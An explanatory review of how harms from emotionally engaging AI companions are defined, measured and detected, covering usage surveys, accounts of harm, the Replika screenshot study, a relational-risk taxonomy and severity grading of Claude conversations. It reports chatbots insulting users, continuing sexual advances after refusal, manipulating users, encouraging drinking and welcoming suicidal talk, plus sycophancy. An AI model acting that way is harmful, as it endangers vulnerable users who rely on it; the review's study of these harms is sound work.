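# Defining and evidencing harms from emotionally engaging AI companions

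## What AI companions are, and what harm and risk mean

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for ongoing emotional or social interaction, as a friend, a partner or someone to confide in. Almost all companions run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to generate likely replies. Replika, an app launched in 2017, gives each user one character with a name and an avatar. Character.AI hosts a large catalogue of characters, many of them written by users. ChatGPT is OpenAI's general-purpose assistant. People use it for tasks such as homework and spreadsheets, and some also confide in it about personal matters such as divorce. Public attention to these products grew after several users, some of them teenagers, died by suicide following long exchanges with chatbots.

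Many definitions are based on what the maker intended. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, defines companions as chatbots "designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interactions" and gives Character.AI and Replika as examples. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) likewise describes systems built for ongoing relationships, with names, personalities and memories. Such definitions are easy to apply, but they leave out most use of chatbots as companions. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites two British findings. Among people who turned to AI for emotional support, only 5% used a chatbot that its maker marketed for companionship, and when another survey asked teenagers about their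 companions, the favourite was ChatGPT. JCOTS concludes that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use as companions has no benefit for policy. Defining companions by use follows that reasoning, but it leaves no sharp line between asking ChatGPT one question about a break-up, which does not make it a companion, and talking to it every evening, which does.

Four features help make these systems emotionally engaging. The first is memory, which lets the program bring up last week's job interview without a prompt. The Psychiatric Times commentary argues that a system that retains a user's history and disclosures feels more relational and so fosters attachment. The second is simulated feeling, conveyed through first-person language, invented self-disclosure and lines such as "I'll miss you" when the user logs off. JCOTS uses the term "emulated empathy" for text that evokes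 an emotional response with no human understanding or experience behind it. The third is constant availability, with replies at any hour for little or no cost. The fourth is sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what users believe even when this makes replies less accurate. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) traces it to training methods that reward replies people perceive as warm. All four features can also help users, because a patient, affirming listener gives some people room to think, so the presence of a feature does not establish whether anyone has been harmed.

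### How many people use them

Survey figures for companion use run from 4% to 72%, and much of that spread comes from the wording of the question. The low figure is from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half of them use chatbots, 44% use ChatGPT, and roughly one in ten or fewer use Character.AI, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) in *Americans and AI 2026*. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of adults say they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots, twice the rate for all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI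 Companions’* (2026) gives a far higher figure, 27% of American adults who use the internet, but its survey counted many kinds of significant social or emotional interaction, including advice on important life decisions and role-play of situations the user might face. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend.

The gap is wider still for teenagers. The 72% comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Its definition included using ChatGPT or Claude "as companions", and teenagers counted as users if they had done so even once; 52% were regular users, meaning a few times a month or more. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey report, gives a narrower measure from the same data, the 33% who used companions for social interaction and relationships. A few months later, Pew asked 1,458 teenagers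 of the same ages what they did with chatbots in general. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Two later surveys found shares close to Robb's one third. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that, in March 2026, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with an AI, or about 32% of all the children in the sample. The share among AI users rose from 29% at ages 9 to 12 to 48% at 16 and 17. Only 5% of AI users did this daily, and only 5% of all the children would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person. Gallup's online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*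 (2026). The evidence suggests that between a tenth and a third of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional or social purposes, and that far fewer do so every day. General usage figures don't measure this kind of use. For example, the 77% of American teenagers reported in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) includes anyone who has used AI in their free time for any purpose.

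### Harm, risk and risk indicators

Suppose a lonely man who lives alone talks to an AI companion every night. *Harm* is an adverse outcome for him, such as sleeping four hours a night and losing his job, or no longer seeing his sister. *Risk* combines the chance of such an outcome with how bad it would be. A one-in-five chance of a few exhausted weeks is a risk, and so is a one-in-100,000 chance of suicide. Ranking these risks requires a judgment about how many exhausted weeks are as bad as a death. A *risk indicator* is an observable sign that may precede or accompany harm but is not itself harm. The man's nightly conversations are one indicator, and an increase from twenty minutes a night to three hours is another.

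Indicators are attractive because they are easy to count. A company's logs contain the hour and length of every session and nothing about the sister. But the same log could come from people in very different situations. The man may have begun to turn down invitations because the companion is easier company. Or his wife may have died in the spring, and the conversation helps him get to sleep when nobody he knows is awake at one in the morning. Turning to an AI for comfort, or *emotional reliance*, is not bad in itself. A count of nightly users is therefore a count of people at some unknown level of risk, and showing how many of them have been harmed takes further evidence.

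### Three accounts of harm

Philosophers define harm in different ways, so two careful people could know everything about the man's life and still disagree about whether the companion harmed him.

On the comparative account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The man may be lonelier than he was last year but unharmed, if he would have been lonelier still without the companion. He may also be cheerful and yet harmed, if he would otherwise have joined a choir and been happier. The judgment depends on how he would have spent his evenings without the companion, and joining a choir is probably not the most likely alternative. Gault reports that six in ten of the young people in Gallup's survey often or always scroll through online content when they are lonely. The account suits experiments because a control group provides an estimate of how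 users would have fared without the companion. However, it has a well-known flaw, which philosophers call the problem of preemption. If the man would have become just as absorbed in Character.AI without Replika, then Replika left him no worse off than he would otherwise have been. He never used Character.AI, so the account implies that neither product harmed him, even though he lost his job. This is a practical problem because the market is full of similar products.

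Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things in which that person has a stake. He gave a special place to welfare interests such as health, emotional stability and the capacity for ordinary social life, which people need whatever else they want. Feinberg still compared what happened with what would otherwise have happened, but he did so for particular interests. The man may have gained comfort and lost the habit of friendship. Even if the two cancel out in an overall score, an assessor who follows Feinberg can record the lost friendships as a setback. But somebody has to draw up the list of interests, and an adult who prefers a companion to dinner parties may object to what is on it. Feinberg added that the criminal law should count a setback as harm only if it also wrongs the person, and that voluntary consent generally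 removes the wrong. A company could therefore argue that the man chose how to spend his evenings, though a critic would reply that he did not know the purpose of the companion's design.

A company can also wrong people without making them worse off. Suppose an app displays a message saying that a user's companion has missed him all day, and he believes it, feels better and sleeps well. He is no worse off, but the company has deceived him, and on many ethical views that alone gives him a complaint. Feinberg would have classed this as a wrong but not a harm in his full sense; others use "harm" more broadly to include it. To prove the wrong, an investigator has to establish what the app displayed, what the company intended and what the user believed, but doesn't have to track how his life goes afterwards. The user's belief is often hard to establish. The complaint is weak if the user takes the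 message as fiction, and much stronger if the user is a fourteen-year-old who takes it literally.

Working definitions often combine these accounts. JCOTS defines emotional and relational harms as negative outcomes for people's psychological states, emotional conditions and social lives. But its list includes both social withdrawal and emotional manipulation, and manipulation can wrong a user even when it leaves them no worse off.

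### Inductive risk

Even with an agreed definition, the facts remain uncertain. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely establishes a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner contrasted testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*.

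Let *p* be the probability that a certain companion design causes serious social withdrawal, *M* the harm from missing a real danger, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Treating the claim as true has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and treating it as false has an expected harm of *pM*, so it is better to treat it as true when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold is 10% if a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad. We cannot set *F* to zero, because false alarms also harm people, such as a widower who loses the only conversation available to him at one in the morning.

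Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, since they can report the probability *p* and leave whoever has to act to weigh the consequences of error. Rudner had already answered that settling on a value of *p* means accepting a claim. Heather Douglas strengthened this answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at the steps that come before any probability. In research on dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver arrived at different tumour counts, and someone had to decide how to classify the borderline slides. Leaning towards "tumour" risks needless regulation, while leaning the other way risks missed cancers. A researcher who sorts ambiguous chat logs into harmful and harmless faces much the same choice. Douglas argues that values may help to set how much evidence is enough, but may not replace evidence.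 The gravity of the man's situation can justify precautions on weaker proof, but it gives no reason to believe that the companion caused it.

JCOTS finds little evidence that design features cause harm across the population. It still recommends legislation because it judges the extreme harms to some users to be grave and the companies' voluntary commitments inadequate.

### Where values enter, and two basic measures

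Defining any category of companion harm involves four value judgements. The first is *what counts*, such as whether to include lost friendships or a comforting deception. The second is *where the threshold lies* between a habit and a problem. Clinicians often place it at functional impairment, the loss of the ability to manage work, study, sleep, self-care or relationships, but a company or a legislature may draw the line much earlier. The third is *how much proof is needed*, which is the question of inductive risk. The fourth is *who bears the consequences of error* while the answer is unknown. Users bear them if companies may sell a product until critics show that it is harmful, but if companies must show safety before they sell, the consequences fall on the companies and on the people whom the product would have helped.

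When researchers count the items in a category, they need to know whether people can apply the category consistently. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often independent judges give the same item the same label. For a rare category, the raw percentage makes the judges look more consistent than they are. If two judges read the same 100 conversations and each marks 10 as harmful, but only 4 of those are the same, they agree on 88 of the 100, mostly because both left 84 unmarked. They would have agreed on about 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. Here that is 6 out of 18, or 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even a perfect score would show only that the judges read the definition the same way, not that the definition is good.

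*Prevalence* is the share of users, conversations or messages in which something occurs, and it can vary widely depending on the unit. Suppose that, of an app's 100 users in a given month, 99 have one conversation each and one lonely man has 30. If all of his conversations involve heavy reliance and nobody else's do, the prevalence of heavy reliance is 1% of users and 23% of conversations.

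## Classifying companion conversations: the Replika study and the Taxonomy of Relational Risks

Conversations with AI companions are private, so researchers can classify only what users choose to share. In the Replika study, *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) classified what the chatbot did in screenshots that users had posted on Reddit. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked from chat histories that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks classifies what the user did and, separately, what happened to the user.

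### Harmful behaviour in Replika screenshots

Zhang and colleagues downloaded the public contents of r/replika, the largest online forum for Replika users, from March 2017 to March 2023. They extracted the text from 40,243 images, most of them screenshots, and discarded those with no usable text. That left 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, each paired with the post it appeared in. A typical excerpt is a few exchanges long.

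Their first codebook came from existing taxonomies of AI harm, which list outcomes such as financial loss and loss of agency. It fitted badly because it had no category for a chatbot that manipulates, harasses or cheats on its user. They replaced it with a list of 13 chatbot behaviours, some taken from research on human relationships. Two researchers labelled 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the other 33,390. Harmful behaviour appeared in 10,371 excerpts, or 29.3%. The percentages below are shares of these harmful excerpts.

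| Category | Share | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial behaviour (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinion (3%) |
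| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on the user, or messages that imply it |

Sexual misconduct made up 16.3% of the harmful excerpts but 4.7% of all the excerpts. Its share of all Replika conversations is unknown.

The study also defines harm broadly. Zhang and colleagues counted *actual harm* when a user reported harm or expressed a negative emotion about Replika's behaviour, and *potential harm* when the behaviour could have had bad consequences. When one user wrote that their daughter had been bullied, Replika's next message said it was Monday and time to get back to work. The user was furious, so this counts as actual harm. In another excerpt, Replika described the French Open as a golf tournament, which probably harmed nobody. Some of the violence came from a popular forum challenge in which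 users gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what would happen. Much of the list therefore consists of behaviour that might lead to harm, and not of adverse outcomes. The unwanted sexual advances are a stronger case of harm. Some users told Replika to stop and the advances continued, and a company whose product does that has arguably wronged those users, regardless of how they felt afterwards.

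The count also depends on who did the labelling. The two researchers agreed reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.67 in every category, and GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs at 0.66. But the researchers found harmful behaviour in only 454 of their 2,000 randomly drawn excerpts, or 22.7%, compared with 29.3% for the whole set. That difference is too large to be chance, so GPT-4o probably applied the categories more loosely. At the researchers' rate, the count would have been about 8,000.

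### Four roles for the chatbot

Zhang and colleagues also asked who started the harmful behaviour and whether Replika took part in it directly, which gives four roles. Replika is a *perpetrator* if it starts the behaviour and carries it out, for example by calling a user a failure. It is an *instigator* if it starts the behaviour but leaves the user to act, for example by bringing up smoking and making it sound appealing. It is a *facilitator* if the user starts the behaviour and Replika joins in or helps, as when it offered to help a user drink heavily. It is an *enabler* if the user starts the behaviour and Replika approves or does not object, as when it responded enthusiastically to a user who had voiced suicidal thoughts.

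The four roles are more useful for deciding what to fix than for assigning responsibility, which is their intended purpose. A perpetrator case is meant to count most heavily against the developer, while an enabler case is meant to suggest that the company failed to add safeguards. But a program cannot bear responsibility, so the company is responsible in all four roles. Fixing Replika's unprompted insults requires better training data, while fixing its cheerful replies to suicidal users requires a system that detects suicidal messages.

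The role assigned to Replika can also depend on where the screenshot begins. In one excerpt, Replika enters a role-play scene carrying beer and cocaine, which makes it the instigator. If the user had asked for a wild party two messages earlier, Replika would be a facilitator, but the excerpt wouldn't show that request.

### What posts chosen by users cannot show

Replika had more than 10 million users by 2023, and about 10,000 of them supplied the excerpts. People post conversations that they find funny, touching or alarming and leave out the dull ones, which makes harm look more common than it is. But they may also keep their most shameful or frightening exchanges to themselves, which would make harm look less common. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's contributors may not represent other users. The 29.3% therefore applies only to the forum and cannot be corrected to give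 a rate for Replika's users as a whole.

Some harms don't show up in screenshots. The lonely man who talks to his companion every night and gradually stops seeing his sister may receive only kind messages, so he has nothing to post, and none of the 13 behaviours would describe his case. Zhang and colleagues discuss the possibility that time with Replika replaces time with friends and family, but their data could not measure it. The study is better evidence that certain kinds of behaviour occurred, because a few clear screenshots are enough to show that. Replika insulted some people who used it for comfort, and it made sexual advances to users who had refused.

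### Classifying by design and by context

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal graph to link companions' traits to their causes and to the harms that follow. It therefore addresses why a product behaves as it does and whether its users end up worse off, which a list of chatbot behaviours does not explain. One trait is the absence of a natural endpoint. Human friendships end when people die, move away or lose interest, but a companion can continue for as long as the company runs it. The paper links this trait to causes such as the commercial incentive to keep subscribers, and to effects such as guilt about leaving, loss of autonomy and less time with other people. It gives the example of a Replika user who had stopped talking to the companion for a day and worried about what would happen to it if the conversations ever ended for good.

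Knox and colleagues analyse four traits in this way and discuss fourteen more briefly. They included a trait if they found it plausibly harmful, and they drew on science fiction as well as real incidents. They acknowledge that the arrows in the graph are hypotheses for other researchers to test. The graph is useful for deciding what to measure, but a trait's presence on it is not evidence that the trait has harmed anyone.

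Knox and colleagues add to the comparative account by saying that a companion harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or worse off than they would have been with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison helps with the problem of preemption. If the lonely man would otherwise have become just as absorbed in Character.AI, Replika can still have harmed him, because a better-designed Replika would not have absorbed him. However, somebody has to say what a responsible design would be, and if the standard is high enough, almost any product harms its users by falling short of it. Knox and colleagues try to avoid this by saying that a failure to benefit someone is not a harm. But suppose a companion makes the man a little happier, and a better one would have made him much happier and got him out of the house. It is then hard to say whether he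 has been harmed or has only missed a benefit.

For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 283 people and analysed 290 first-hand descriptions of bad experiences with chatbots. They identified 19 AI behaviours, 21 negative psychological impacts and 15 kinds of user context. A classification of chatbot behaviour alone would miss that the same behaviour can affect people differently. The team illustrate this with composite characters, including John and Leah, who both receive harmful suggestions. John, who is restless but coping, loses trust in the chatbot. Leah, who is struggling with her body image, receives a suggestion to "regain discipline" and comes to physical harm.

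The survey cannot measure how common such experiences are, because it included only people who reported both a negative psychological impact from a chatbot and personal experience of mental health difficulties. About half of the descriptions mentioned interference with daily activities, but that proportion applies only to this selected group. Most cases also involved ordinary assistants, with ChatGPT accounting for 70.3%, and the most common purpose was getting advice.

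Chandra and colleagues count emotional attachment to an AI and a preference for talking to AI over people as negative impacts in themselves. *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, by Markham, Remfry and colleagues, similarly lists "overdependency and addiction" as one of 11 groups of harm. Because such lists define attachment as a harm, they can't be used to test whether attachment leads to harm.

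### Separating reliance from harm

The Taxonomy of Relational Risks distinguishes *emotional overreliance* from *relational harm*, either of which can occur without the other. For Nguyen and colleagues, emotional reliance becomes overreliance when it grows increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. Relational harm is an adverse outcome that arises within or through the relationship.

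The threshold for overreliance is hard to set. Researchers who study decision aids have a fairly clear one. A doctor overrelies on a diagnostic program when they accept a wrong answer from it. Comfort can't be judged right or wrong in this way. Nguyen and colleagues looked for observable behaviour that suggests compulsion, exclusivity or lost autonomy, because they did not want to rule on how much comfort is too much. This makes the category easier to apply, though choosing those qualities is still a value judgement.

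The team built the two lists separately. For overreliance, they searched a decade of research on social chatbots, found about 600 candidate papers and kept 44 that described observable behaviour. They grouped the behaviours and merged those that overlapped, which left 14. For relational harm, they searched for research on harm in relationships, including friendships, romances, therapy and relationships with AI. They kept 69 papers and derived 35 harms from them. Twenty affect the individual, such as loss of autonomy or sadness. Ten affect a relationship between two parties, such as dependency or loss of trust, and five affect a person's wider social life, such as isolation or divorce.

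An adverse state counts as relational harm only if it has a meaningful link to the AI. The AI's behaviour may have provoked or worsened the state, or the state may have come from an event within the relationship or from reliance on the AI. Distress that a user brings from elsewhere and merely talks about does not count, and annotators record no harm if the transcript leaves the link unclear. One man turned to Replika after discovering that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and it responded by asking for his name. Under this rule, his distress at that response counts, but his heartbreak over the marriage does not.

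Other cases are harder to judge by the rule. One user told a dating-coach chatbot about having cheated on a partner. The chatbot encouraged the user to reflect on this, and the user asked why talking about the cheating always brought on the urge to cry. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this as an instance of sadness that accompanied trust in the chatbot. A good friend might rightly have prompted the same tears. Another user said that talking to a companion had revealed how lonely they already were. Under the rule, an assessor judges whether the AI had a part in a bad feeling. On the comparative account, the assessor would also have to judge whether these users would have been better off without the conversation, which can't be determined from a transcript.

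### How well the annotators agreed

Five of the researchers, from computer science and communication, coded the transcripts. Three to five of them read each transcript and independently decided which codes applied to each user turn, taking the surrounding dialogue into account. They then reviewed the combined labels, disputed any they thought wrong, and kept the labels that a majority supported.

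Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement before this discussion using Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance, but it can handle more than two judges. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They could calculate it for 36 of the 49 codes, and the median was 0.76. Compulsive return, where a user keeps going back to the AI despite trying to stop, had the lowest value, 0.53, and is one of the behaviours closest to the definition of overreliance.

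These are good figures for such subjective material, but some details are puzzling. The annotators recorded divorce once in the dataset, with an alpha of 0.66 and raw agreement of 33.3%. If annotators disagree two-thirds of the time on a yes-or-no question, alpha cannot be above zero, so the two figures must cover different sets of decisions. Raw agreement on a single turn would be 33.3% if two annotators applied the code and a third did not, which would mean the annotators were split on the study's only recorded harm to a user's wider social life.

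### What they found in 114 conversations

Participants in an earlier survey had agreed to donate the conversations. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts that consisted entirely of role-play, because a user who speaks as a character may not be expressing their own feelings. That left 114 conversations from 110 adults. Of these conversations, 72 (63.2%) contained at least one overreliance behaviour and 12 (10.5%) contained at least one relational harm. Overreliance behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of the users' 12,726 turns, and the 117 recorded instances of harm appeared in at most 0.9%.

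| Overreliance behaviour | Instances | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Shares their private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusts the AI's personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Depends on the AI for comfort | 178 | 16 |
| Defers to the AI on emotional matters | 87 | 13 |
| Is upset when the AI departs from its role | 42 | 8 |
| Picks up emotions from the AI | 32 | 9 |
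| Fears losing the AI, or changes to it | 27 | 2 |
| Sees the AI as part of their identity | 26 | 3 |
| Is hurt after conflict with the AI | 24 | 6 |
| Claims the AI is uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 |
| Feels less alone | 7 | 4 |
| Feels less need to talk to others | 5 | 5 |
| Keeps returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

A few users account for most of the overreliance. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all the turns that showed it, and two contained 43%. The median among the 72 conversations was four such turns. Most users showed little or no overreliance, so an average across all users would describe almost none of them.

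The 63.2% is also less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common behaviours are sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a companion. Many people would expect both from anyone who uses a companion app as its maker intended. Four of the codes come much closer to the definition of overreliance: compulsive return (1 conversation), claims of exclusivity (5), less need for other people (5) and deference on emotional matters (13). Together they appeared in at most 24 of the 114 conversations, or 21%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that disclosure, trust and companionship are not inherently harmful, and they say that treating the AI as a companion is weak evidence of risk on its own. But a conversation that contains only that behaviour still counts towards the 63.2%.

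The 10.5% is uncertain for other reasons. The users were volunteers, and even in a random sample, 12 cases out of 114 would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 18%. Some of the 12 cases were mild, such as one in which a user found a new chatbot's sense of humour irritating and turned down its offer of friendship. On the other hand, the annotators found no instances of 13 of the 35 harms, including depression, isolation and social exclusion, which are among the outcomes that worry critics most. These harms may have been rare among these users, but users who experienced them would not necessarily have mentioned them to their companions.

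Many of the transcripts were also too short to show a habit developing. Of the 130 donors in the dataset before role-play was removed, 63 supplied usable timestamps, and their median chat history spanned about a tenth of a day. Someone may share a great deal in two hours, but a record that short can't show whether they will still depend on the app in six months.

### Overlap between the two lists

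The taxonomy's main advantage is that it lets researchers test whether overreliance goes together with harm instead of assuming that it does. But the two lists describe the same things in places, and there the test is uninformative.

"Feel less alone" is the clearest problem on the overreliance side. It applies when a user describes the AI as relieving loneliness in a way that fills a gap in human connection. Under the taxonomy, a widower who says that his companion makes the evenings less lonely has shown a sign of overreliance, although this relief may be the app's main benefit to him. If the companion made him lonelier, the annotators would record loneliness as a harm, but the taxonomy has no code for a user who is better off. Only four conversations contained "feel less alone", so it has little effect on the totals, but it would affect what a company that adopted the scheme looked for.

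Dependence is coded as both a behaviour and a harm. The behaviour "emotional dependence" means relying on the AI for comfort or emotional relief, while the harm "dependency" means relying on it for support or guidance in a way that has become potentially problematic, for instance because it is excessive or reduces autonomy. When a user relies heavily on a companion, an annotator can easily apply both codes to the same turn. Unsurprisingly, dependency was the harm most often found alongside emotional dependence, with 11 co-occurrences.

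Distress also overlaps with an overreliance behaviour. One woman complained that her companion no longer seemed to care whether she came back. Nguyen and colleagues use a remark like this to illustrate both attachment distress, which they class as an overreliance behaviour, and distress, which they class as a harm. Their rule for linking harms to the AI adds to the overlap, because an outcome can qualify by resulting from reliance on the AI.

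Some of the co-occurrence therefore follows from the definitions, and the remaining evidence is weak. At least 60 of the 72 conversations with overreliance behaviours contained no recorded harm. These 72 need to be compared with the 42 conversations that had no such behaviours, but the paper does not give a rate of harm for that group. Even if the rate was zero, the shared definitions could explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues say that their data cannot establish that overreliance causes or predicts harm, but they suggest that the behaviours are useful risk indicators. A convincing test would drop the overlapping codes, follow users over months and measure outcomes outside the chat, such as sleep and time with friends. The researchers recommend prospective studies of this sort.

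### Automated detection and false alarms

Five people could read the 114 conversations in this study, but a company with millions of users would need software to classify theirs. Companies already have reason to want such software. OpenAI, for example, has its own taxonomy of emotional reliance, and Munmun De Choudhury, who co-supervised this study, sits on its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could detect each of the 14 overreliance behaviours. To protect the donors' privacy, they ran three open models themselves: Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7. For each behaviour, a model received a definition, a marked turn and up to five messages on either side, and had to answer yes or no to whether the turn showed the behaviour.

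A detector's *recall* is the share of real cases that it finds, and its *precision* is the share of the cases it flags that are real. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Nguyen and colleagues called a detector satisfactory if its F1 score for the behaviour was at least 0.70 and its average F1 across the "yes" and "no" answers was at least 0.80. Detectors for 12 of the 14 behaviours met this standard.

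That result somewhat overstates how well the detectors work. For each behaviour, the team tried 24 combinations of models, prompts and settings and reported the best, using the same data to choose it and to score it. Some of the scores also depend on very few examples. "Feel less alone" had a perfect score, but its recall was 0, 0.5 or 1 in every test, which is what you would expect if there were only two real cases to find. The two failures were compulsive return and less need to talk to others, where no detector found a single case. Both behaviours are central to the idea of overreliance.

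The test sets also contained far more overreliance than real conversations do. For every turn that showed a behaviour, the researchers included four that did not, to compare common and rare behaviours on equal terms. Claims of exclusivity, in which a user presents the AI as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable, therefore made up one in five test turns, but only 16 of the 12,726 turns in the full dataset, or about one in 800. Nguyen and colleagues warn that precision in the test does not estimate precision at the rates found in the full dataset.

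A detector that finds all 16 exclusivity claims and wrongly flags 2% of other turns would raise about one false alarm in a test set with 16 real cases and 64 other turns, so its precision would be about 93%. In the full dataset, which has 12,710 other turns, it would raise about 254 false alarms, and its precision would be 16/(16 + 254), or about 6%. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but the full dataset has many more turns that it can wrongly flag.

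The 2% false-alarm rate is hypothetical, and the best real detector for exclusivity claims made no false alarms in testing. But with about 12 real cases and five different sets of negatives, the test included only about 240 turns that the detector could have wrongly flagged. Making no errors on 240 turns is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%, which would still produce more than 150 false alarms across the full dataset of 12,726 turns. The true rate might be much lower, especially as the researchers made half of the negatives difficult on purpose. The test is too small to show this, and running the detector on the full dataset would be far more informative.

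Whether 6% precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. By the threshold for inductive risk, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if missing a real case would be at least 16 times as bad as responding to a false one. That may be true when the response is a brief message encouraging a user to think through their own view before asking for the AI's, but it is much less plausible when the response locks a widower out of the app or reports him to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that more intrusive interventions need stronger evidence, and that an automated flag should never be enough for a high-stakes one.

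They also recommend responding to recurring patterns instead of single flags. This would filter out some errors, but any rule for identifying patterns has to account for how much a person talks. At a 2% false-alarm rate, someone who sends 50 messages would receive about one false flag, and someone who sends 2,000 would receive about 40. A rule that simply counted flags would pick out the heaviest users, whether or not they were overreliant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which grades the severity of problems in conversations with Claude, guards against a similar mistake by stating in its grading prompt that extensive use does not equal dependency. Errors can also repeat. For example, a user who often jokes that nobody else understands them may trigger the same false alarm every week.

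Another drawback of looking for patterns over time is that a company must analyse months of intimate conversation. Nguyen and colleagues warn that it could keep the results as a lasting profile of the user, or use them to increase engagement. A flag that identifies someone who would find it hard to leave is as useful to a team selling subscriptions as it is to a safety team.

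## Grading severity: the study of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, grades conversations on a scale from none to severe. A yes-or-no detector that flags both a user who enjoys an evening chat and one who can't choose a meal without asking a chatbot can't distinguish between them. The team took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, from one week in December 2025. No researcher read them. One Claude model discarded those that looked irrelevant, such as requests to fix code, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,233.

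The study is about disempowerment, which partly overlaps with emotional harm. Sharma and colleagues define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose the lonely man asks Claude why his sister hasn't called. If Claude convinces him that she dislikes him when she is only busy, it has distorted his beliefs. If it persuades him to put his pride above a relationship he cares about, it has distorted his value judgement. If it drafts a cold message that he would never have written himself, and he sends it, it has distorted his action.

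This definition leaves out some of the outcomes that most worry critics of companions. A man who values close friendships and has none may still count as empowered, provided he sees his situation accurately and acts on his values. The definition also covers much that has nothing to do with companionship. In one group of conversations graded moderate, people had Claude write whole news articles for them. If a student submits an ethics paper written by Claude, the severity is graded mild, but for a science paper it is graded none, because only the ethics paper involves values.

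### Seven scales with four levels

Opus 4.5 graded each conversation on seven scales as none (0), mild (1), moderate (2) or severe (3). Three of the scales measure *disempowerment potential*, which is how much an exchange could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. On the scale for beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.

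The other four scales measure *amplifying factors*, conditions that may make disempowerment more likely but do not amount to it. They are authority projection (placing the AI's judgement above one's own), attachment, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability. Attachment is therefore a risk indicator in this study, whereas Nguyen and colleagues list it among the relational harms.

| Level of attachment | What it means | Example from the grading instructions |
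|---|---|---|
| None | The user finds the AI useful and has no emotional bond with it | Thanks it for help with a conflict at work |
| Mild | The user enjoys the conversations and may build a routine around them | Has a cup of tea and a chat when there is something to think through |
| Moderate | The user needs the AI emotionally, prefers it to people, or cares more about its approval | Starts telling a friend about a problem and wishes the AI were listening instead |
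| Severe | The user's identity and self-worth depend on the AI | Can no longer tell their own thoughts from the AI's |

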